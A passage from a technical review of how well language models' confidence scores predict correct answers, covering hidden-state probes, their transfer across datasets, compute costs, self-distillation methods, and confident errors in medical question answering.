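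Two datasets can look alike and still require different probes. FinQA and TAT-QA both ask for numbers from company filings, but in Wang's tests, moving a probe from one to the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually ranked answers on the new dataset worse than the output signals did. Because the problem was in the ranking, recalibration would not have been enough.

### Comparing the studies

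| Study and shift | Training data | Base rate, old to new | AUROC, old to new | ECE, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, textbook to other styles | 800 supplied answers | 50% to 50% | 0.775 to 0.685 | 0.231 to 0.378 |
| Mishra and colleagues, MedQA to MedMCQA | 800 supplied answers | 50% to 50% | 0.775 to 0.561 | Not reported |
| Kyriakou and colleagues, French to Russian exam questions | Own answers to at most 4,215 questions | 27% to 22% | 0.78 to 0.72 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
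| Xi and colleagues, trivia to EntityQuestions | About 10,000 own answers | 73% to 27% | 0.948 to 0.913 | 0.015 to 0.014 |
| Xi and colleagues, trivia to mathematics | About 10,000 own answers | 73% to 94% | 0.948 to 0.864 | 0.015 to 0.398 |

The size of the change in accuracy does not predict what happens to calibration. ECE stayed the same when accuracy fell by 46 percentage points on EntityQuestions, but rose sharply when accuracy fell by five points in Russian. In the style test, the base rate did not change.

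More training labels may help, since the best-calibrated probe had the most. But the studies differ in their models, prompts and penalties, and none varied the number of labels while measuring calibration on new data. A large training set does not guarantee transfer. Wang's FinQA training set had about 6,100 questions, and the ranking still degraded.

The probes also had different targets. Mishra and colleagues' probe was trained to predict whether a supplied answer was true, while the others predicted whether the model's own answer was right. The small training set and the weak penalty are enough to explain the poor calibration in the medical test, so the target need not be the cause.

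### Conditions for better calibration on new questions

A probe is likely to be better calibrated than prompted confidence on new questions when the following conditions hold. Direct tests support some of them, and others are inferred from comparing studies that differ in several ways at once.

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The new questions need the same kind of knowledge or reasoning | Tested | Trivia to other facts kept the scale, and trivia to mathematics lost it |
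| The probe still ranks answers well on the new dataset | Tested | It failed between two sets of financial questions and on MedMCQA, so a shared subject is not enough |
| The model's stated confidence is badly off on the new questions | Tested | The probe won on all the factual sets but lost on mathematics, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.045 |
| The probe is well calibrated on new questions of the original kind | Inferred | The probe with the lowest ECE at home transferred best, but no study isolated this factor |
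| The training questions range from easy to hard | Inferred | This would explain why scores fell correctly on harder factual questions |
| The target, prompt and token position match those used in training | Mostly inferred | SAPLMA's scores were too high on sentences that a model wrote, but no study changed each of these separately |
| If only the scale has shifted, labels from the new questions are available | Partly tested | Platt scaling cut ECE in the medical style test, but nobody tried it for the Russian or mathematics shifts |

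The first three conditions can be checked with graded answers from the new setting, which is safer than judging by how similar the questions look. This check is essential for medical answers that a model writes itself, because the medical test above used supplied answers and the successful factual transfers did not involve medicine.

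## What each method costs, and how to avoid needing hidden states

A probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but building one takes thousands of graded answers and access to the model's hidden states. Prompting methods need little preparation, but some multiply the computation needed for every answer.

| Method | Extra computing per answer | Labels to build it | Access needed | When the model or task changes |
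|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | None | None | Token probabilities | Recalibrate |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | None | Text | Recalibrate and recheck the prompt |
| P(True) | One pass over question and answer | None | Token probabilities | Recalibrate |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | Eight generations | None | Text | Recalibrate |
| Linear probe | One inner product | Thousands | Hidden states | Collect new answers and labels, then retrain |
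| Stated confidence fine-tuned on probe scores | A few tokens | Thousands | Hidden states and weights to build, text to use | Retrain the probe, then the model |

Every method also needs a few hundred labels for recalibration and testing. Guaranteeing an error rate for answers that score above a threshold takes more labels, as a later section explains. The inner product, $w \cdot h$, is the probe's weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, which has 3,584 or 4,096 of them in the models that Wang tested.

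### An example with 100,000 answers

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters answers 100,000 questions, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 200 in each answer. The model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, so we assume that writing a token takes five times as much computing time as reading one. Each question then takes as much computing time as reading $500 + 5 \times 200 = 1{,}500$ tokens, and all 100,000 take as much as reading 150 million tokens.

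| Method | Extra tokens read per answer | Extra tokens written per answer | Extra cost, in millions of read tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Linear probe, once built | 0 | 0 | Close to 0 | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 20 | 5 | 4.5 | 3% |
| P(True) | 750 | 1 | 75.5 | 50% |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800% |

The probe's 100,000 inner products take about 410 million multiplications. A model of this size needs about 8 billion to process a single token, so scoring every answer with the probe takes about a twentieth of the computation the model needs for one token.

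Software that keeps the model's intermediate results in memory doesn't have to read the same prompt again. This lowers the total for self-consistency to 800 million. If P(True) is a follow-up question in the same conversation, with 50 tokens of new instructions, its total falls to 5.5 million.

### When a probe repays its fixed cost

The probe also takes some one-time compute. In this example, writing 10,000 training answers takes the equivalent of 15 million read tokens. Software can grade multiple-choice or numerical answers with almost no compute. For free text, suppose a language model four times the size reads 750 tokens and writes 10 to grade each answer. Grading then takes the equivalent of $10{,}000 \times 4 \times (750 + 5 \times 10) = 32$ million read tokens, which brings the total to 47 million.

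Dividing the fixed cost by another method's cost per answer gives the number of answers after which the probe is cheaper:

| Compared with | Software grades the answers | A language model grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 1,250 | 3,900 |
| P(True) in a new prompt | 20,000 | 62,000 |
| Stated confidence | 330,000 | 1 million |
| Token log-probability | Never | Never |

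Over 100,000 answers, a probe with model-graded labels therefore costs less than P(True) in a new prompt and far less than self-consistency. It never costs less than token log-probabilities, so where those are available, a probe is worth building only if it gives better scores.

A probe is unlikely to save money if experts must grade the answers used to train it. If an expert needs two minutes per answer, 10,000 labels take 333 hours, or about $33,000 at $100 an hour. If reading a million tokens costs $0.20, eight-sample self-consistency costs $240 for 100,000 answers, so the probe would have to score nearly 14 million answers to recover the cost of the labels. Accuracy is therefore a better basis than cost for choosing between the methods when expert labels are needed.

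### Repeating the work after a change

The fixed cost has to be paid again for each new model or task. A company that handles three tasks and replaces its model twice a year needs six probes a year, and it has to recover the cost of each one before the next replacement. Wang concluded from the transfer results for financial questions that a probe has to be trained separately for each task.

Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states. *HARISSA* (2026) fine-tunes models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It then fits new probes on the fine-tuned model's own answers and recalibrates them.

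A probe may need retraining even when only the sampling temperature changes. Xi and colleagues applied probes trained at a temperature of 0.6 to answers sampled at 1.5. For Qwen3-14B, average ECE was 0.043, about the same as the 0.047 of a probe trained at 1.5. For Ministral-3-8B, it was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a probe trained at 1.5.

### Recalibration when only text is available

A user of a text-only service cannot run a probe, because the service doesn't return hidden states, but they can still recalibrate the model's stated confidence. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested this on questions about medical images. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed-ended questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. With the best prompt, ECE on the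 open-ended questions was still 0.356.

Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged, as expected, so Byun and colleagues added a signal that measures how the model's output changes when the image is altered. Adding this signal raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eight models. The signal needs no hidden states but requires extra model calls.

### Teaching a model to state a probe's score

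Someone who has the model's weights can use a probe during training and then release a model that needs no probe. Xi and colleagues call their version Probe-SD, for probe-guided self-distillation. It uses the probe's scores as training targets for the model's stated confidence:

1. **Sample answers.** The original model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, with written reasoning and a stated confidence. This produces 300,000 candidates.
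2. **Score them.** A probe trained on graded answers gives each candidate a score $p$ between 0 and 1.
3. **Overwrite the numbers.** Software replaces the stated confidence with $100p$, rounded and kept between 1 and 100. It also replaces any confidence number in the reasoning, but leaves the answer and all other text unchanged.
4. **Filter the candidates.** Software discards reasoning that contains several confidence numbers or one that contradicts the final number. A second language model then rates whether the wording fits the new score, and only candidates with the top rating can enter the training set. Each question contributes at most one.
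5. **Fine-tune.** A base version of the model, from before it was trained to follow instructions, learns to reproduce 10,000 of the edited answers. Training updates all the weights and makes two passes over the data on eight graphics processors.

In one example, Qwen3-14B was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with 85% confidence, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the answer 0.665, so the software changed both mentions of 85 to 66. The wrong answer stayed in the training data because the purpose is to teach the model how confident to be, not to correct its facts.

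The filter can distort the training set. For Ministral-3-8B, only about 19% of candidates with probe scores below 0.2 passed the filter, because the model's uncertain reasoning was long and often contained several confidence numbers. Choosing the final 10,000 answers to match the original mix of difficulty and accuracy lowered the average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105.

The table shows how well Qwen3-14B's confidence worked on TriviaQA and, on average, on the three factual datasets absent from training:

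| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned on its original numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD with one score per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

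Fine-tuning on the original numbers changed little, so the new numbers account for nearly all of the improvement. Probe-SD kept most of the probe's benefit, but its ECE on the new datasets was almost twice the probe's. The version with one score per question gives every answer the average probe score of the 20 candidates. It helped more on Ministral-3-8B, where it lowered ECE on the new datasets from 0.140 to 0.089.

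At the lengths in the example above, sampling 300,000 candidates would use 450 million read tokens, as many as eight-sample self-consistency on 37,500 answers. Fewer might be enough for some models, because Qwen's first acceptable candidate was usually the first or second tried.

Training a model to state its confidence well may not require a probe. Xi and colleagues also tested ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the stated number directly, using correctness labels and a penalty based on the Brier score. On the new datasets, ConfTuner had a slightly worse ECE than Probe-SD (0.125 compared with 0.113), but a better AUROC (0.815) and a better Brier score (0.136 compared with 0.147).

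ConfTuner's weakness was inconsistency. About 22% of its responses also stated a confidence within the reasoning, and in 28% of those, that number differed from the final confidence by more than 20 points. With Probe-SD, the figure was 0.1%. These inconsistencies matter more to someone who reads the reasoning than to software that uses only the final score. ConfTuner was trained only once, so the small differences between the methods are uncertain.

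### Why measured accuracy was a worse training target

On new datasets, the model trained on measured accuracy had twice the ECE of the model trained on average probe scores, even though measured accuracy had less error as a target. If a model answers a question correctly in 14 of 20 samples, 70% is a direct estimate of its chance of being right. With ten samples per question, measured accuracy had a typical error of 0.077 for Qwen, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score.

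Xi and colleagues tested whether the advantage of training on probe scores came from how the scores rank the answers or from how their values are spread. They trained one model on targets that ranked the answers by measured accuracy but had the same spread of values as the probe scores. Its ECE on the new datasets was 0.233, no better than with measured accuracy alone. They trained another on targets that kept the probe's ranking but had the spread of the measured accuracies, and its ECE was 0.145. Most of the probe's advantage therefore comes from its ranking.

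The likely reason is that the probe's score depends only on information in the hidden state, which the model can learn to use on new questions. Measured accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state doesn't capture. A model can memorise these differences for the training questions but can't apply them to new ones. Consistent with this, the models trained with the probe's ranking reproduced their training targets more closely.

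Most of the gain came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly. These questions made up 56% of the new datasets but accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between training on measured accuracy and training on targets that kept only the probe's ranking. The model trained on measured accuracy was still too confident on such questions. On training questions with measured accuracy below 5%, its stated confidence missed the target by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 for Probe-SD.

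These tests used only Qwen. The explanation requires that the base model being trained has the same information in its hidden states as the model the probe reads, and the tests don't show this directly.

Probe scores also had the advantage on multiple-choice questions. Qwen's ECE on MMLU was 0.023 with Probe-SD and 0.109 with measured accuracy, and on MMLU-Pro it was 0.058 and 0.130, respectively.

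Measured accuracy has the practical advantage of requiring only text and correctness labels. It may be the best target available on services that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its hidden states.

### Changing fewer weights

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) also used probe scores as targets for stated confidence, but trained only LoRA matrices. Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence after fine-tuning recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to rank answers. A figure above 100% means the stated confidence ranked answers better than the probe did.

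The method worked less well on larger models. At 70 billion parameters, it needed two stages of training and closed only 66% of the gap between stated confidence and the probe. That result used the probabilities of the confidence tokens rather than the number the model wrote, so it would not help a user who sees only text. The reported ECE of 0.042 was measured after Platt scaling, so calibration still required a separate set of labels.

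Training data for confidence needs to include plenty of answers that should get a low score. Cacioli's original plan for training Gemma 3 4B on self-consistency kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were then close to 95%, so the model learned to state high confidence everywhere, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Including the other questions produced the improvement to 0.774 described earlier.

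### Predicting later confidence before the answer

Distillation can also remove the need to generate an answer first. A model's hidden states usually contain more information about whether its answer is right after it has answered than before it starts. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, therefore trained a predictor used before the model answers to estimate the output of a probe used afterward.

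The later probe learns from correctness labels and reads the hidden state after the model has answered and received a prompt asking for its confidence. If its score for question $i$ is $t_i$, the early predictor $D$ reads the hidden state before the answer, $h_i^{\text{pre}}$, and learns to minimise

$$\sum_i \bigl(D(h_i^{\text{pre}}) - t_i\bigr)^2$$

The predictor is a ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

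| Type of question | Early probe trained on labels | Early predictor trained on later scores | Later probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the later probe. The predictor worked on other datasets of the same type, but much less well on a different type, such as when moved from facts to mathematics.

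Kale estimates that the later probe takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as the early predictor, because the model must first answer the question. The early predictor saves this compute when its score is used to decide whether to answer at all or whether to send the question to a larger model. If the model is going to answer anyway, most of the saving disappears. The early predictor also cannot help choose between answers, because its score depends only on the question.

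With 25 examples, the predictor was better calibrated than an early probe trained on 25 correctness labels, and its performance levelled off at 300 to 400 examples. But its targets came from a later probe trained on the full training set, about 1,000 labelled answers per dataset, so the method needs far more than 25 labels in total. It reduces computation, but it still requires hidden states when in use, so it doesn't help users who can't access them.

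### What is lost by changing the model

Unlike a probe, fine-tuning a model to state better confidence can change its answers. Gemma 3 4B lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on trivia after fine-tuning on self-consistency. Training on wrong answers probably didn't cause this, because the failed version, trained only on questions where the most common answer was right, lost just as much.

With Probe-SD, Qwen's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 74.9% on TriviaQA and from 25.8% to 27.9% on the other factual datasets. Xi and colleagues attribute this to starting from the base model, which recalled more facts. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 94.4% for the original model. The original figure covers only the 70% of answers with a readable confidence score, so the real difference may be smaller or larger. A model fine-tuned without the probe scores reached 89.7%, which suggests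 that the new confidence numbers did not cause the drop.

Starting from a base model also discards what the original model learned in its later training, including how to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 10,000 trivia answers is unlikely to restore all of this. Fine-tuning the original reasoning model instead kept Qwen's accuracy at 25.8% on the new factual datasets, with an ECE of 0.135 instead of 0.113. Either way, fine-tuning changes the model, so earlier tests of its accuracy and safety no longer fully apply.

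Later training can undo the calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning produces well-calibrated confidence, while common forms of reinforcement learning and preference training make models overconfident. But reinforcement learning can improve calibration if it rewards accurate confidence, as described earlier. Either way, a developer who trains the model further should measure its calibration again before using the scores.

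Changing the model also doesn't add information that the probe lacked. On multiple-choice answers that stayed wrong in all four option orders, the Probe-SD model's stated confidence averaged 0.69, about the same as the probe's 0.67.

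## Confident errors in medical question answering

A health service could use a language model's confidence to decide which of its answers a clinician checks. The clinician would read and correct the answers with low scores, and those with high scores would go out unread. Errors in the unread answers can reach patients, so safety depends mainly on the high-confidence tail, the answers with the highest scores. Most published measures of calibration give little information about how common wrong answers in that tail, or confident errors, are.

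### A low ECE with twice the expected errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions. It gives 900 answers a score of 0.97, and 846 of them (94%) are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.60, and 60 are right. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = 0.9 \times |0.94 - 0.97| + 0.1 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.027$$

This is well below the usual standard of 0.05. But the 900 answers with a score of 0.97 contain 54 errors, twice the 27 that the score implies. A clinician who reads only the 100 low-scoring answers finds 40 errors and misses the other 54, which are more than half of the total.

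ECE measures the gap between scores and accuracy, and a small gap can mean a large relative difference in the number of errors. At a score of 0.60, accuracy 0.03 below the score means 43 errors per 100 answers instead of 40. At 0.97, the same gap means 6 errors instead of 3. ECE is also the same whether scores are too high or too low. If the 900 answers had scores of 0.91, ECE would still be 0.027, but the scores would imply 81 errors, more than the actual 54.

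A small group of answers can have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than the ECE, because ECE weights each group's gap by its size. If the most confident group contains a share $w$ of the answers, its gap can be as large as $\text{ECE}/w$. With an ECE of 0.027 and 20% of the answers in that group, the gap could reach 0.135, so answers scored 0.97 might be right only 83.5% of the time.

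Other summary measures don't solve the problem. The maximum calibration error in the example is only 0.03. The AUROC is 0.68, and it would stay the same if the two scores were 0.97 and 0.10. The useful figure is the selective risk at the threshold, which is 6% at 90% coverage.

### Stated confidence in six commercial models

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 in each of 20 specialties. Each model explained and chose an answer, then rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt. The table shows averages over the specialties.

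| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its stated confidence is realistic.

Boie and colleagues wrongly take an ECE of 0.10 to mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong. A model that scores every answer 0.60 and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10 but no high-confidence answers. A model that scores every answer 0.85 and is right 95% of the time has the same ECE because its scores are too low. A model that scores every answer 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though one answer in twenty is a confident error.

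### Stated confidence against token probability

In 2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). They recorded two scores for each answer: the confidence the model stated and the probability it gave to the option letter it chose. Stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability did better for every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

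For each model and score, they then found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results if a user accepts every answer scored above that threshold.

| Model | Score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stated | 66% | 26% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Token | 79% | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated | 90% | 72% | 18% |
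| Llama 3.1 70B | Token | 66% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Stated | 95% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | Token | 66% | 37% | 27% |

GPT-4o was right on 89% of the questions, so it would give about 110 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. A user who relied on the model's stated confidence would accept about 616 answers, of which 29 would be wrong. A user who relied on token probability would accept about 717, of which 14 would be wrong. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds for accepting an answer using the same questions.

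The thresholds also show that scores can be bunched near the top of the scale. For GPT-4o's token probability, the best threshold rounded to 100%, so an answer with a raw probability of 0.99 would still be sent for review. Only 66% of the answers below the threshold were right.

In newer models, stated probability can be a better score than token probability. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) compared the two for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off. On 915 diagnostic cases, stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.728 and token probabilities 0.670. On 500 questions about research abstracts, the figures were 0.786 and 0.560. The prompt may explain part of the reversal, since it asked for a probability for every option, while the earlier study asked for one number.

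### Differences between specialties

An average over all medical questions can hide a specialty in which confidence is much less reliable. In Boie and colleagues' test, mean ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Each model answered only 100 questions per specialty. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% accurate would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.05 by chance, depending on how many bins its answers fill. Chance alone could therefore explain the skin result, but not the result for social and preventive medicine.

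In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. Six were common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and five, such as occupational therapy, were less common in medical benchmarks. The models wrote full answers that ended with an option letter.

The best of the confidence methods they compared was semantic entropy, a relative of self-consistency. The software samples ten answers to a question and computes

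$$H = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of samples that choose option $k$. If all ten samples agree, $H$ is 0. If they split evenly between two options, it is 0.69. A lower value means higher confidence.

Even with this method, the models that ranked their answers well often had unrealistic scores. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the highest overall AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it answered only 51% of questions correctly but ranked its answers better than any other model did. In paediatrics, Llama 3.1 70B was better calibrated than DeepSeek-R1-70B, although it answered 85% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 89%.

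The speech-language pathology questions or their answer key may be defective. Every model answered only 27% to 35% of these questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 70 billion. DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 31% in this specialty and at least 83% in every other. A wrong key would make correct high-confidence answers look like confident errors.

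Testoni and Calixto also built a score that takes less compute, using the written reasoning of two models. It is a regression on the length of the reasoning, the number of self-directed questions and the number of times "Wait" appears. After training on 40% of the answers, it had an ECE of 0.014 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.039 for s1.1-32B, compared with 0.051 and 0.065 for semantic entropy. Its AUROCs were lower, at 0.793 and 0.769 compared with 0.837 and 0.861. The regression was trained on correctness labels, which semantic entropy doesn't use, and this probably explains much of its better calibration.

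These results show that the same threshold is likely to produce different error rates in different specialties. They don't show how large those rates would be, because measuring them requires counting the errors above a threshold.

### Errors among answers scored at least 0.90

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* reports confident errors for 13 decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All 13 answered the same 1,273 licensing-exam questions in October 2026. Among answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across the models.

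| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 0.90 | Error rate among accepted | Share of all errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 88.3% | 0.901 | 68.9% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4% | 0.892 | 68.1% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 0.811 | 79.9% | 10.8% | 50% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 59.1% | 12.8% | 28% |

Jev's high probabilities were accurate. Its 877 accepted answers had an average probability of 0.982, which implies about 16 errors, and 15 were wrong. Solar Decide's 1,017 accepted answers had almost the same average, 0.979, so a user who saw only the probabilities could not tell the two models apart. That average implies about 21 errors, but 110 of Solar Decide's answers were wrong.

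Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, but its high-confidence answers were wrong much less often than Solar Decide's. This was because it gave only 16% of its answers a high score, so a clinician would have to read the other 84%. Solar Decide Flash had almost the same AUROC as Kev 4B, but it gave high scores to nearly four times as many answers, and those answers were wrong four times as often.

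The same question can also fall on either side of the threshold from one run to the next. Over three runs, Jev gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability on only 45% of the questions. The average change between runs was 0.014 to 0.015, but that is enough to move an answer from 0.89 to 0.90, where it is no longer reviewed. Four of the 13 models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, returned identical probabilities every time.

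### The same threshold on harder questions

Jev's error rate of 1.7% did not hold on other medical questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested the same version of Jev on three other benchmarks and compared it with GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, using GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities. MetaMedQA contains 1,373 exam questions, some with no correct medical answer among the options. PubMedQA's questions are about whether a research abstract supports a conclusion, and DiagnosisArena's are about the diagnosis in difficult published cases.

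| Benchmark | Jev, coverage at 0.90 | Jev, error rate | GPT-6 Sol, coverage at 0.90 | GPT-6 Sol, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 52.9% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 14.1% |
| PubMedQA | 76.8% | 12.2% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
| DiagnosisArena | 17.3% | 24.1% | 71.1% | 8.9% |

On the diagnostic cases, Jev accepted far fewer answers, as was appropriate, but nearly a quarter of those it accepted were wrong. Its error rate in the tail was almost three times GPT-6 Sol's, yet the difference in ECE (0.105 for Jev and 0.084 for GPT-6 Sol) was within the range of chance. The models differed mainly in ranking, with AUROCs of 0.645 for Jev and 0.768 for GPT-6 Sol, and in accuracy, which was much higher for GPT-6 Sol.

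On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence score of at least 0.90 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers (76%), and Jev did so for 48 of its 346 (14%). GPT-6 Sol could match Jev's accuracy on accepted answers with a stricter threshold. When the thresholds were set to accept about half of each model's answers, 94.2% of GPT-6 Sol's accepted answers were right, compared with 93.9% of Jev's. GPT-6 Sol's scores were inflated, but enough of its right answers still ranked near the top to match Jev. Comparing the two models at a fixed threshold of 0.90 therefore reflects how they use the scale as well as how well they can identify their own errors.

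Of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors on MetaMedQA, 178 came from the 277 questions whose correct response was "None of the above" or "I don't know or cannot answer". The benchmark's error rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary exam questions. They are more relevant to a patient whose record lacks the information needed for an answer.

### The most confident fifth in English and Arabic

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted 7B, on 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. To measure errors among the most confident answers, Mariya ranked the answers by the difference in probability between the two most probable options and accepted the top 20%, rather than every answer above a fixed score.

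| Model and language | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 63.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2% | 54.3% |

For Qwen in English, accepting only the most confident fifth of answers removed most errors, but in Arabic more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong. The two question sets differ in subject, level and number of options, so the gap may not be due to language. Either way, a coverage level that is safe on one set of questions could be unsafe on another.

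The raw probabilities were far worse at estimating the chance that an answer was right than at ranking answers. Qwen gave a probability above 0.99 to 68.9% of its English answers, and only 65.6% of those were right. A user who accepted every answer above 0.99 would have accepted about 670 wrong answers across 2,816 questions.

Temperature scaling cut Qwen's English ECE from 0.386 to 0.068, but it made the highest scores too low. On one test split, answers in the highest bin had an average score of 0.828 and an accuracy of 92.3%. No score reached 0.90, so a threshold of 0.90 would have sent every answer to review, including the 169 in that bin. Because a single temperature is fitted to all the answers, the best overall fit can still be wrong for the highest scores. For Jais in Arabic, scaling lowered ECE to 0.042 by moving nearly every score close to the model's 31% accuracy. The scores were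 then well calibrated, but so similar that they were little help in choosing which answers to trust.

### Evidence strength in hidden states

An answer can match the answer key and still rest on weak evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether language models represent how well evidence supports a clinical claim. The study used 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 20,611 claims, each with one of four evidence grades from "high" to "very low". A linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of each claim, and the model also chose a grade in response to a separate prompt.

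The median accuracy was 47.1% for the probe and 22.2% for the stated grades, compared with 25% for random guessing. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the true grade "low", so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it found anything useful. Its rank correlation with the true grade is better evidence, at 0.342 compared with −0.034 for the stated grades. A second probe, trained to flag weakly supported claims, had an AUROC of 0.692.

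The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from about 14,000 graded claims. About 96% of the graded claims report findings of single trials, and their grades depend on how each trial ranked on automated risk-of-bias scores. The prompt did not explain this rule, so a model could judge the evidence reasonably and still choose the "wrong" grade. Showing the models eight graded examples did not help, and their median accuracy with the examples was 21.8%.

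Tayebi Arasteh found that the signal came largely from the wording of the claims and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems. It was also weaker in larger Qwen3 models, with the AUROC falling from 0.757 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 at 14 billion. The result supports the view that hidden states contain information missing from a model's stated grades. It doesn't show that a probe would catch wrong answers, because a well-supported claim can be false. The study's data include 395 medical practices that seemed well founded until later trials overturned them.

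### Probes in the medical tail

A limited search of preprints found no study that reports how often a probe's highest-scored answers to medical questions are wrong. Mishra and colleagues examined a medical probe's most confident errors by hand, but the answers came from the dataset, not the model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested estimators that use hidden states on models' own answers to MedMCQA, and found that accuracy hardly rose with confidence. Wang's probe identified errors that a model repeated in every sample, but the questions were financial.

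The nearest general evidence comes from Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*. They trained probes on the hidden states of six models and tested them on MMLU, whose 57 subjects include several medical ones. Their measure, EURO, makes the cost of an accepted error depend on the threshold $\tau$. Each right answer accepted earns $1-\tau$ and each wrong answer rejected earns $\tau$, and the total is then divided by what a perfect estimator would earn:

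$$\text{EURO}(\tau) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right, accepted}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In the example of 1,000 answers, a threshold of 0.9 gives $(0.1 \times 846 + 0.9 \times 40)/(0.1 \times 906 + 0.9 \times 94) = 0.69$. Accepting every answer would give 0.52, and sending every answer to review would give 0.48. The scores are useful, but 0.69 is well below the 1.0 that a reader might expect from an ECE of 0.027.

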